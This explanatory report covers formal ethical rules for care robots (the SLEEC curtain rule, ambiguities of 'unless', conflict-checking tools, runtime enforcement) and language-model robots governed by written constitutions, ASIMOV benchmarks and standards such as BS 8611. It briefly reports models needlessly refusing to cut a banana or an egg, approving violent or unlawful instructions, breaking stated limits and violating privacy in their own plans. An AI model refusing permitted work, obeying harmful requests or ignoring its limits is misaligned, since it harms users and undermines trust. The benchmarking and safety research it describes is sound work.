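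Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health workers, lawyers and ethicists to work with engineers on the rules. Their method starts from Ross's prima facie duties and adds principles from medical ethics, law, professional codes and local customs, without ranking them in advance.

A single principle can lead to very different actions. Respecting a user's dignity can mean addressing her as "Professor" or "Rabbi", keeping her personal information confidential, letting her make her own tea, helping her put on religious clothing, and leaving doors open so that she can move around easily. But she needs the door closed while she is undressed, so rules based on the same principle can conflict.

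In the second stage, the group finds a proxy for each principle, such as assent for autonomy. For the dressing robot, privacy becomes a matter of who can see the user while she is undressed and who gets her data. The engineers then list the robot's capabilities, and the group discusses how each affects the proxies.

This discussion can change the robot's design as well as its rules. For example, the dressing robot can call the support team using only sound, because the user may be undressed when the robot needs help. Infrared or ultrasound motion sensors also raise fewer privacy concerns than camera-based ones.

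The group can now write its first rules. Townsend and colleagues give three:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
- When the robot cannot find a garment, it informs the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, it calls support by video.

The garment rule expresses a small part of dutifulness, since it requires the robot to report a failure. The video rule already contains a privacy condition. The curtain rule has no conditions, so it needs the most work.

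### The curtain rule, clause by clause

As it stands, the curtain rule protects the user's autonomy, because the robot does what she asks in her own home. But a dressing robot will often get this order while she is undressed, and then her wishes conflict with her privacy.

Townsend and colleagues settle this by asking which principle matters more in this setting, and for dressing they choose privacy. They add an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. They record that the exception helps privacy and explainability but harms her autonomy and psychological health.

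The group then looks for new problems. A user may become very upset if her robot refuses to open her curtains, and Townsend and colleagues rate this harm as severe. They therefore add another exception that lets the robot open the curtains if she is highly distressed. This helps her autonomy and psychological health but reduces her privacy.

The finished rule has a basic response, a privacy exception and a distress exception. It covers four situations:

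| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot does | What this protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Opens the curtains | Autonomy |
| Yes | No | Keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy, and with it her dignity |
| Yes | Yes | Opens the curtains | Psychological health and autonomy, but not privacy |
| No | Yes | Opens the curtains | Autonomy and psychological health |

The rule is much better than blind obedience, but it treats a calm user worse than an upset one. If a woman wants the morning sun and doesn't care who sees her, the robot refuses her request unless she becomes highly distressed. If users should have as much choice as possible, the rule needs a further exception for someone who has told the robot beforehand that she doesn't mind being seen.

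Under the distress exception, the robot also goes straight from refusing to open the curtains to exposing her. A human carer would look for something in between. This robot's main job is dressing people, so it could offer her a dressing gown first. Townsend and colleagues suggest an exception for night-time, when the robot can open the curtains without exposing her if the lights are off.

They expect such improvements to continue indefinitely, because nobody can list every circumstance in advance. In practice, the group stops when another round would not make anyone more confident in the rule.

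### What does "unless" mean for a user who is dressed but distressed?

A program can follow the curtain rule only if "unless" has an exact meaning, which it lacks in ordinary English. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. If Ana is not in Rome, she attends. If she is in Rome, most listeners assume she doesn't attend, but the sentence doesn't rule out her joining remotely.

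SLEEC rules close this gap by adding "in which case". Troquard and colleagues define the whole construction as two ordinary conditionals:

(O₀ unless C₁, in which case O₁) = (¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₁ → O₁)

Here each C is a condition and each O is something the robot has to do. If C₁ is false, the robot does O₀, and if C₁ is true, it does O₁.

The curtain rule has two exceptions, so its meaning also depends on how one groups them. Troquard and colleagues place the distress exception inside the privacy exception. Their translation then has three parts:

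- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ undressed ∧ not highly distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ undressed ∧ highly distressed → open

Distress affects the robot's response only if the user is undressed. A user who is dressed and distressed falls under the top line, so she gets the basic response.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, use a slightly different curtain rule in a paper for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In their version, the distress exception makes the robot warn the user and then open the curtains. They describe the active exception in words as the last one in the list whose condition holds. They also give a formula, which makes exception number i out of n active if and only if:

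C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁, when i < n

C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ, when i = n

The words and the formula give different results for the user who is dressed but distressed. For her, C₁ (undressed) is false and C₂ (distressed) is true. According to the words, the distress exception applies because it is the last one whose condition holds, so the robot warns her and opens the curtains. In the formula, the privacy exception requires C₁ and the distress exception requires both C₁ and C₂. Neither is active, so the robot follows the basic rule and opens the curtains without a warning.

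A rule with several exceptions can be read in two ways. In the last-match reading, the last exception whose condition holds always decides. In the chain reading, an exception counts only if the conditions of all the exceptions before it also hold. The formula and Troquard and colleagues' translation both follow the chain reading. Both readings give the same result for the original curtain rule, because the robot opens the curtains for a dressed and distressed user either way. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another way of grouping the exceptions, which produces the last-match reading when worked out with their own definition.

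For the curtains, the worst outcome is a pointless warning or a missing one. The stakes are higher in a rule from De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. It belongs to a humanoid robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient isn't ready at mealtime, the robot reminds him to eat, with three exceptions:

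- unless he is asleep, in which case it wakes him gently, and alerts the nurse if this fails within five minutes;
- unless he is in REM sleep, in which case it lets him sleep and informs the nurse;
- unless he is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts the nurse.

For a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia, the two readings give these results:

| The patient is | Chain reading | Last-match reading |
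|---|---|---|
| Awake | Reminds him to eat | Alerts the nurse |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wakes him, and alerts the nurse only if this fails | Alerts the nurse |
| In REM sleep | Alerts the nurse | Alerts the nurse |

The software uses the chain reading, so under this rule an awake patient whose blood sugar is falling gets only a reminder, which is probably not what anyone wanted. The robot can also alert staff when it detects anomalies in a patient's health data, so the patient might still get help, but not because of the mealtime rule.

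The last-match reading isn't always better. In another rule, the same robot delivers the patient's planned meal unless he wants something outside his diet, in which case it explains why he should keep to the plan and still delivers the planned meal. A further exception lets it bring a different, approved dish if he has trained well or is particularly distressed. In the chain reading, this exception applies only if he asked for other food. In the last-match reading, it applies whether or not he asked, so a patient who trained well and was looking forward to his planned lunch would have it replaced.

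Agreement between the two readings falls quickly as a rule gains exceptions. A rule with n exceptions has 2ⁿ combinations of conditions, and the two readings select the same clause in only n + 1 of them. They agree in three of four combinations when there are two exceptions, but in only four of eight when there are three, although some combinations may be impossible in practice.

Different tools also seem to use different readings. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt et al., 2023) describes a version of the curtain rule in which high distress overrides both the basic response and the privacy exception, which fits the last-match reading. Calinescu and colleagues likewise apply the outermost exception if its condition is true. A team that checks its rules with one tool and runs them with another could therefore get behaviour it had not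 checked.

A simple precaution is to write out every combination, as in the curtain table, and show them to the people who proposed the rule. A nurse can spot the wrong entry for hypoglycaemia without knowing logic. The team could then move that case into a separate rule, which would alert her whether or not the patient was asleep.

### How software finds rules that clash

*LEGOS SLEEC Tool for Formalizing and Analyzing Normative Requirements* (2025) notes that the people who write rules for robots often have different goals and may lack technical expertise. A lawyer and an engineer, for example, can each write a sensible rule, but the robot may be unable to obey both. Software can find many of these conflicts.

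Getir Yaman and colleagues built SLEECVAL, a tool for writing these properties as rules. The rule writers first define events, such as a request to open the curtains, and measures, which are values the robot can read, such as whether the user is undressed. They then write the rules in a restricted form of English, with time limits where needed.

SLEECVAL translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for systems that react to events. An event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. For each pair of rules that share an event or a measure, the program FDR4 explores the sequences of events that both rules permit. If it reaches a point where no further event can happen, not even a tock, the rules conflict.

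The first set of rules for the dressing robot contained this pair:

- **Rule A:** when the user asks for open curtains, open them within 3 seconds.
- **Rule B:** when the user asks for open curtains and is undressed, do not open them.

FDR4 finds a sequence that leads to a dead end. The user asks for the curtains to be opened, she is undressed, and three tocks pass, each representing one second. A fourth tock would break the deadline in rule A, and opening the curtains would break rule B. The conflict depends on the deadline, because without one the robot could wait until she was dressed and then open the curtains.

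The tool shows the team this sequence but does not determine which rule should take priority. That is a moral choice, which Townsend and colleagues made in their privacy exception by combining the two rules into one.

SLEECVAL also looks for redundant rules, which add nothing to another rule. In the dressing example, one rule requires the robot to finish dressing the user once it has started, and another requires it to finish within two minutes. Any robot that obeys the rule with the deadline also obeys the one without it, so the tool marks the rule without the deadline as redundant. Two minutes is very little time to dress someone with a physical impairment, but the tool can't detect this, and a team that deleted the redundant rule would keep the more questionable one.

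SLEECVAL found four conflicting pairs and two redundant ones among the nine rules for the dressing robot. It ran 27 checks in under 30 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and Getir Yaman and colleagues estimate that 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes. Eight people, including lawyers and philosophers, tried the tool on their own projects. They found the language intuitive but wanted clearer explanations of the conflicts.

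Time limits can also create conflicts that are hard to spot by reading the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give an example with the ALMI care robot. One rule requires the robot to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another bans the call for four minutes if the user falls and does not assent to it. If the smoke alarm goes off one minute after she falls and refuses help, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because even an alarm at the moment of the fall allows two minutes for the call.

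Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. A two-armed robot can steady a user while holding her towel or her walking frame, but not both. The LEGOS tool therefore analyses all the rules together. It also takes into account what the robot must still be able to do, which is how Calinescu and colleagues found the problem of the unconscious woman in the rule about falls. They fixed it by limiting the ban to responsive users. The robot then needs a new ability to check whether a user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether she answers.

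Once the rules are consistent, engineers have to check that the robot's design obeys them. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a robot designed to finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The checker finds a case where the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help only after five minutes, although the rule allows four. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) demonstrates tools for the whole process on the dressing robot, from collecting the rules to checking the design.

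### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Rules can also take effect while the robot is working. Casadei and colleagues propose CO-SLEEC, a method that uses context-oriented programming. In this style, one command has several versions, and the software switches between them as circumstances change.

The command "open the curtains" would have a basic version and one for each exception. One part of the software monitors the conditions, such as whether the user is undressed, and another activates the matching version before any request arrives. When the user asks, the robot runs whichever version is active. Programmers can then see which piece of code belongs to which exception, and experts can write the rules without knowing how to program. Casadei and colleagues describe the design in three pages and report no measurements.

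De Sanctis and colleagues chose a different approach for the robot in the rehabilitation centre. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, is a separate program that supervises the robot. It works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions that the rules use, such as "the user is not exercising".
2. An enforcer applies the rules to these conditions and works out what the robot is obliged to do.
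3. An executor translates the obligation into tasks, which override what the robot had planned.

The robot may change its behaviour only when it can do so safely. The rules are stored separately from the rest of its software, so somebody can replace them while the robot is running. The same group illustrates the process with firefighting drones in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026).

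One of the exercise rules shows what the enforcer does. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and then shows him the next exercise. If he has done too few repetitions, it encourages him instead. If it has already encouraged him, it asks on its screen how he is and what he would like, which might be a longer rest. If he then turns out to have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

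De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot doesn't interrupt a session whenever a patient is merely unmotivated. But under this rule, the robot also doesn't alert the nurse when a patient has completed every repetition and hurt his knee. They accept that other parts of the robot's software have to handle severe physical problems.

In a test of 750 cases with randomly generated conditions, the robot's obligations matched the expected ones every time. The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of that time. The average delay is about a fortieth of the three seconds that the dressing robot had for the curtains, so it is no reason to leave the rules out.

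De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the system enforces ethical principles effectively, but the result supports only the narrower claim that the software follows its rules. The expected answers came from the same formal reading of "unless" that the software uses, so a mealtime rule that gave only a reminder to a patient with falling blood sugar would still have passed. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to recognise whether anyone was asleep, tired or in pain.

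### Who decides what counts as "highly distressed"?

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is highly distressed, which nobody has defined. Crying, shouting and a raised pulse could all be signs of high distress, but some people are naturally loud, and others have an illness that stops their face from showing what they feel. The wording also varies between papers. Townsend and colleagues write "highly distressed", SLEECVAL uses a scale on which distress can be high, and Casadei and colleagues' rule requires only that the user is distressed. A robot that followed this last wording literally would expose an undressed user at a much lower level of distress.

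Even with a good definition, detection errors could defeat the rule's purpose. As an illustration, suppose undressed users ask for open curtains 500 times and are highly distressed on 10 of these occasions. A detector that is right 90% of the time would recognise 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 490. The robot would open the curtains 58 times, exposing a user who was not highly distressed in 49 of those cases.

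The robot also can't tell why she is distressed. Townsend and colleagues added the exception for a user who is upset by the refusal, but the rule applies to any distress. A woman who is frightened because she feels watched, and who in her confusion asks the robot to open the curtains, would end up in full view of the street.

Rule writers should decide what a robot does when it lacks information, instead of leaving this to the choice of a variable. In one of Troquard and colleagues' programs, any fact that isn't in the robot's data counts as false. This program records whether the user is dressed, so a robot that can't tell treats her as undressed and normally keeps the curtains closed. SLEECVAL's rules record whether she is undressed. If a programmer applied the same convention to them, a robot with a broken camera would treat her as dressed and open the curtains.

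### When the experts disagree

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that discussion may not produce agreement and can reveal deeper disagreement than anyone expected. In that case, they want the group to identify the conflict openly and agree on how to proceed without resolving it. That still leaves open what the robot should do about the curtains in the meantime.

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts to review their rules, and the experts disagreed mildly about one that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without his consent. Two thought it protected his autonomy. Another saw it as a legal requirement that did not promote autonomy, and the researchers adopted that view. The disagreement was easy to settle because it did not affect what the robot does. A dispute about whether to expose a distressed woman would be much harder to settle by picking one expert's view.

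All four experts were academics in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC methods. They helped improve the rules, for instance by adding one for patients who complain of being tired. But nurses and patients might have objected to different things, such as a robot that asks about pain after too few repetitions.

### Consistent rules that are still wrong

A set of rules can pass every check for conflicts and still be bad. For example, if a robot's only rule is never to open the curtains, there is no other rule for it to conflict with. Tools such as LEGOS can catch this mistake if somebody has specified that the robot must be able to open the curtains, but they can't detect a need that nobody thought of.

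Two rules from Townsend and colleagues show how easily a robot's rules can be inconsistent. Under the first, the robot closes the curtains when it dresses the user, unless it is on the third floor or above. Presumably nobody can see in from the street at that height, although people in a block of flats opposite could. Under the second, the robot refuses to open the curtains while the user is undressed, whatever the floor. On the fifth floor, the robot may therefore dress a woman with the curtains open, but if they are closed and she asks it to open them, it refuses.

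A conflict checker has no reason to object, since the robot can obey both rules. The woman would probably notice on the first morning.

De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the robot's rules are complete, so they treat it as being in an ethically acceptable state whenever no rule applies. Townsend and colleagues, whose process they follow, regard specifying principles as inherently incomplete. If Townsend and colleagues are right, there may be no applicable rule only because nobody foresaw the situation, so the robot still needs a default for such cases.

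Teams can find some of these gaps before installing a robot in a home by acting out a whole day with it, including the visitors, the broken camera and the flats across the road. They should also record every time a user objects to something the rules allowed, because each one may point to a missing exception.

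## Can a robot run by a language model be told in plain words to behave well?

The curtain rule works only because somebody has defined every event and condition in it. A robot run by a language model can also take instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "respect the user's privacy". Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to program laws written in English. Developers can now put a list of principles, which researchers call a robot constitution, in front of every request to the model.

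### How a language model chooses an action

A language model estimates which words are likely to follow a given text. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a method called SayCan that turns these estimates into a choice of action. Developers list the actions a robot can perform and describe each in a few words. For every action, the language model estimates how well the description continues the request, and other software estimates how likely the robot is to succeed. The robot picks the action with the highest product:

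score = p(description | request) × p(success | description, current state)

Suppose a woman tells her robot that she is cold. With illustrative numbers, the scores could be:

| Action | Fits the request | Robot would succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the blanket | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Close the window | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Make tea | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The robot brings the blanket. Neither number directly measures whether the action is right, so the robot might pull the blanket off her sleeping husband unless the text mentioned him and the model accounted for him.

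A vision-language model works with pictures as well as text, so it may be able to detect the husband. Some models break a request into steps, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) describes others that mark where in a picture the robot should act.

Because of this flexibility, fixed rules cover less of what the robot does. The curtain rule takes effect when the user asks for open curtains. If she instead asks the robot to make the room more cheerful, the model may decide to open them without triggering the rule. Engineers could extend the rule to every opening of the curtains, but they would have to foresee the same problem for everything else in the flat.

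Sermanet and colleagues call the common-sense limits on a robot's behaviour "semantic safety". A robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or point a knife at a person. Such limits are hard to list in full. Sermanet and colleagues favour written constitutions because people can read and edit them, and because a shared constitution can set the same standard for different models.

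### Generating a constitution from imagined accidents

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, did not want to rely only on principles that people had thought up in advance. They generated rules from pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing head cameras:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggests a change that would make an ordinary scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table.
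2. An image generator makes the change.
3. Gemini invents several roles for the robot in the new scene, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. A robot butler shouldn't swing the chainsaw, but a demolition robot may cut a table leg with it.
4. Gemini writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. A merging program adds each one to the constitution only if it covers something new and does not conflict ethically with the rules already there.

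Another program amends each rule by having a language model generate a case in which following the rule would be wrong, then rewrite the rule to cover that case. Asimov's first law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the program changes the ban on injury into a duty to minimise harm. It repeats this until it finds no more such cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

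The amendments resemble the exceptions in SLEEC rules, but a machine writes them, and they can make the rules very long. Ten rounds of amendment expanded one constitution of 128 rules from 12,520 to 297,982 characters, or about 2,300 characters per rule. The result is roughly as long as a short novel, so a care-home resident almost certainly wouldn't read it, though in theory she could.

### What the rules require on dignity, privacy and consent

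A constitution of 32 rules generated from the pictures covers distress, hazards and even compost bins, but it does not mention privacy, consent or dignity. A longer one from the same source covers privacy and consent. The word "dignity" appears in a constitution that the researchers derived from a language model's memory of 824 works of science fiction. Applied to the older woman who lives alone, the rules leave the difficult questions open:

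| Property | Rule, in short | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dutifulness | Report problems to a human supervisor | Who supervises a robot in her own home? |
| Absence of harm | Avoid causing harm, distress or confusion | Which is worse for her, a refusal or exposure? |
| Privacy | Do not use personal information without authorisation | Does her daughter's authorisation count? |
| Consent | Obtain consent before performing any action | What if she is unconscious? |
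| Dignity | Treat sentient beings as having inherent worth and dignity | Which behaviour would violate this? |

When the woman is undressed and asks for the curtains to be opened, the rule about following instructions favours opening them, and the rule about privacy favours leaving them closed. The constitution does not rank the two rules, so the model has to decide. With the SLEEC rule, she can at least find out beforehand what the robot will do.

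Whether the robot should keep her secret about the tablet is also hard to decide. The science-fiction constitution requires the robot to respect people's autonomy and use their data only in their interest, but it also forbids withholding information from human experts when a patient's care depends on it. A model could cite one rule for keeping the secret and another for telling the nurse.

Still, general principles can cover cases nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a model told to respect privacy might well keep the front door closed while someone inside is undressed.

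Automatic generation also produces strange rules, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". A robot that helps people bathe could not close the bathroom door if it followed this rule. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution for the place where the robot will work, and they offer theirs for research only.

### What does the ASIMOV benchmark measure?

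To find out whether constitutions help, Sermanet and colleagues built a set of test questions called ASIMOV. It has three parts:

- **Multimodal:** pictures with instructions, including the altered scenes. Some instructions make sense only with the picture, such as placing a finger under an object.
- **Injury:** written scenes based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a man slices carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget the guard.
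- **Dilemmas:** conflicts between goals, many of them from science fiction.

The model has to answer whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements, so guessing would score about 50%.

These are some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the whole benchmark:

| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people |
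|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendments | 33,776 | 86.7% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| "Do no harm" | 12 | 86.3% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| Act as a good person would, amended once | 929 | 88.8% |

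The longest constitution, which is the length of a short novel, scores only 4.1 percentage points higher than no constitution. The three words "Do no harm" come within 1.4 points of it, which suggests that the model already had most of its good judgement. The 32 unamended rules made the model's judgements worse, and so did amending Asimov's laws. With 1,140 human judgements to compare against, chance alone could shift a score by about a point, so the small differences in the table mean little.

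In their summary, Sermanet and colleagues give a more impressive-sounding comparison, 84.3% with the best constitution and 58.6% without one. Both figures are averages that include a second test, in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad. For the best constitution, the other score in the average is the 87.7%. The second test shows that detailed rules help when the model's own values are unreliable, but including it exaggerates how much the rules add to a model that already has good values. Sermanet and colleagues also chose the best of 339 constitutions after seeing the scores, and they acknowledge that the model without a constitution was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question.

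Short lists of rules look more promising when only the injury questions are counted. Six generated rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 94.7% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report published at the same time, also found improvements from constitutional methods in tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of Gemini adapted to robots. A list of six rules is also short enough for a resident to read before the robot arrives.

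In live trials over video calls, a model with a constitution correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana and objected when a hand was on the board instead. On another occasion it refused to allow the banana to be cut because it classed it as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Some people would agree about the egg, but others would soon get rid of a kitchen robot that refused to cook eggs.

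### How well do newer models recognise danger?

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. ASIMOV-2.0 covers only physical safety, so its scores don't measure respect for dignity or privacy.

One question describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and judge how telling the grandmother would change the danger. Other questions use short generated videos, or pictures in which the model has to point to objects that a particular robot can safely handle.

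The main results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and smaller models were:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for the three large models |
| Recognise whether the injury could be severe | 88.7% on average for the three large models |
| Judge how an action would affect the danger | 74% for the top models |
| Judge the severity of the danger after the action | 66% for the top models |
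| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were good at recognising that a pill is dangerous to a child but much worse at judging whether a response would help. They also recognised danger less well in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini estimated the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury to within 0.75 seconds on average, which is impressive for a model watching a video, but a robot would also need time to reach the scene.

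The last row of the table is the most relevant to telling a robot in plain words how to behave. Each model received the limits as ordinary sentences, such as that the robot needs two arms to lift anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and can't lift anything heavier. Even in the best result, the model violated a limit in more than a third of cases. A model could understand a limit perfectly and still violate it, because it had to infer an object's weight or balance from a picture.

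Training the model helped more than changing the wording of its instructions. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots on 200 extra examples, each with a picture, a limit and a worked answer. The answers listed every object, marked whether it was within the limit and only then pointed. After further training that penalised violations, this model broke the limits less often than any of the others. Its written reasoning also became half as long.

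Smaller models generally did worse. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. This is a problem for a robot that processes its pictures on board to protect privacy, because it can run only a smaller, faster model. Letting the models reason longer before answering narrowed such gaps, but a robot has little time to reason in an emergency, such as when a child has a pill in his mouth.

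These scores describe models from 2025. Their successors may do better, so a manufacturer needs results for the exact model in its robot.

### Does the robot treat everyone alike?

A robot could judge danger well and still treat some people worse than others. Azeem and colleagues tested this with tasks from research on human-robot interaction. They used SayCan but assumed the robot could perform every action equally well, so the choice depended only on the language model.

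In some tasks, the model completed a sentence about one person, choosing how far away the robot should stand, what expression it should show, how much to trust the person as a co-worker, or how urgently to rescue them. In others, it chose between two people, for example whom to ask to do the laundry or whom to help first in a hotel lobby.

The researchers repeated each task with descriptions that varied by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. Where the model had to choose between two people, they also swapped their order and averaged the results, because a model that preferred whoever was named first could otherwise look biased against a group. For example, if a model picked the adult over the child with a probability of 0.9 when the adult came first and 0.7 when the adult came second, the result would be 0.8.

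Several highly rated language models gave discriminatory answers. They labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, for instance, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Azeem and colleagues included some derogatory terms because users may say them to a robot.

One objection is that the tasks forced an answer. A model that had to rate its trust in a person as low, medium or high could not reply that disability is irrelevant to trust. But a robot has to stand somewhere, so it can't always avoid the choice either. The results show what could happen if a designer included such descriptions in the prompt. Leaving them out is a sensible precaution, although a robot might still learn the same details from conversation or its camera. A robot also needs some of these details, since it shouldn't lead a wheelchair user to the stairs.

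The person affected may never notice this kind of indignity. If a care robot stands half a metre farther from one resident because of her nationality, she sees only how it treats her. Testers therefore have to compare how the robot treats different residents, or give it the same task twice and change only the description of the person.

Azeem and colleagues also gave models unrestricted requests in ordinary language and tested whether they would reject harmful ones. Every model failed. Between them, the models approved dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including sexual predation and taking away people's mobility aids. A robot that approves taking away a walking frame would fail someone like Louis, whose daughters-in-law took his sticks, far more seriously than one that nags him.

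The study dates from June 2024, and the models have changed a lot since. ASIMOV-2.0 tested newer models, but only on physical danger, so its scores do not show whether those models would still trust someone less because she cannot speak. A developer would have to repeat the comparison with its own model before putting the robot in a home.

### From a good answer to good behaviour

Most of these tests give the model a scene and ask it for a judgment. In a home, the robot must first notice that there is something to judge. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a model's false perceptions become a safety problem once the robot relies on them to choose what to handle or what to assume. For example, a robot that follows its privacy principle could still open the curtains while a woman is undressed if its model wrongly detects a dressing gown on her.

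Good behaviour also involves more than accepting or refusing. A considerate carer would offer the woman a dressing gown first, but a test with yes-or-no answers can't measure whether a robot would do the same. *EmbodiSafety* criticises such tests for this reason and also examines whether a robot should recover from a problem by itself or hand over to a person. In the privacy tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5 always picked an acceptable action from a list but often violated privacy in its own plans.

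A single accuracy score also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the robot makes. Refusing to cut a banana and agreeing to cut when a finger is under the blade each count as one error. For a home robot, testers should report missed dangers and needless refusals separately, because a manufacturer can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

Developers can add safeguards that do not depend on a single judgement. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a second model that would check every instruction against the constitution before the robot carried it out. They did not build the complete system, and two similar models could make the same mistake. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which a model reasons about safety before acting and simpler systems prevent collisions. Fixed rules could add another layer for known cases such as the curtains, and the constitution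 could cover the rest.

Even then, a model follows instructions only with some probability. Suppose testers ask a robot in 100 different ways to brighten the room while an actor plays an undressed user, and it never exposes her. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. At two such requests a day, that would mean up to 22 exposures a year. To show that the robot would expose her less than once a year on average, the testers would need about 2,200 trials without a failure, and they would have to repeat them whenever the manufacturer changed the model.

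## What do standards and laws require, and how is compliance shown?

A manufacturer that ran 2,200 curtain trials without a failure would know a lot about its robot, but a woman deciding whether to let it into her flat would still have to trust what the company told her. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a community study of robots for well-being, asked how they could know that such a robot was safe. The study notes that commercial auditing services exist for AI software but are still limited for robots. It also cites Winfield and Studley (2023) on a gap in the regulation of robots in private homes.

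Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define three terms in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Regulations are rules that an authority sets for safe design and operation. Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with those rules. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on proving compliance.

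Most standards are voluntary (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*). But governments can require compliance by law, or buy only products that comply. For example, a city that runs care homes could refuse to buy a robot whose maker has not assessed its ethical risks.

### BS 8611 and ethical hazards

In 2016 the British standards body BSI published BS 8611, a guide to such an assessment. Designers who follow it identify ethical hazards, judge the risk and reduce it, much as they do for physical hazards. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote its definitions. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people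 are exposed to the hazard. The guide lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction, loss of trust and infringements of privacy.

*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account of the guide's first edition, explains that safety features are part of ethical design because most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress, which are psychological hazards. Designers following the guide should also assess perceived harm, because people can be afraid of a machine that could not hurt them. A robot that approaches with its arms straight out would need this assessment even if it always stopped in time.

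Another listed hazard is a robot's inappropriate trust in a human, which can put the robot under malign or inadequate control. For example, a visitor could get a resident's tablets from the robot by claiming the doctor has approved it. For this hazard, the guide suggests checking the software and asking experts.

As a general principle, a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a person doing the same job. This standard is sensible for bathing or lifting, since nurses can also embarrass people, but it is less helpful for risks that no nurse poses, such as filming every bath and sending the video to a manufacturer.

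Nobody can claim to comply with BS 8611, because it contains only guidance and recommendations. A company can truthfully say that it used the guide, but a "BS 8611 certified" label would be meaningless. This caution is justified because a tester needs a precise ethical specification, which may be difficult to obtain, and the same robot may pass with one group of users and fail with another.

The first edition also left out "non-embodied autonomous systems", so it offers little help with a software agent that exceeds its authorised scope. The current edition is still a guide, but according to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), it covers a robot's whole life cycle and should make ethical risks easier to identify.

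### Assessing a robot teddy bear

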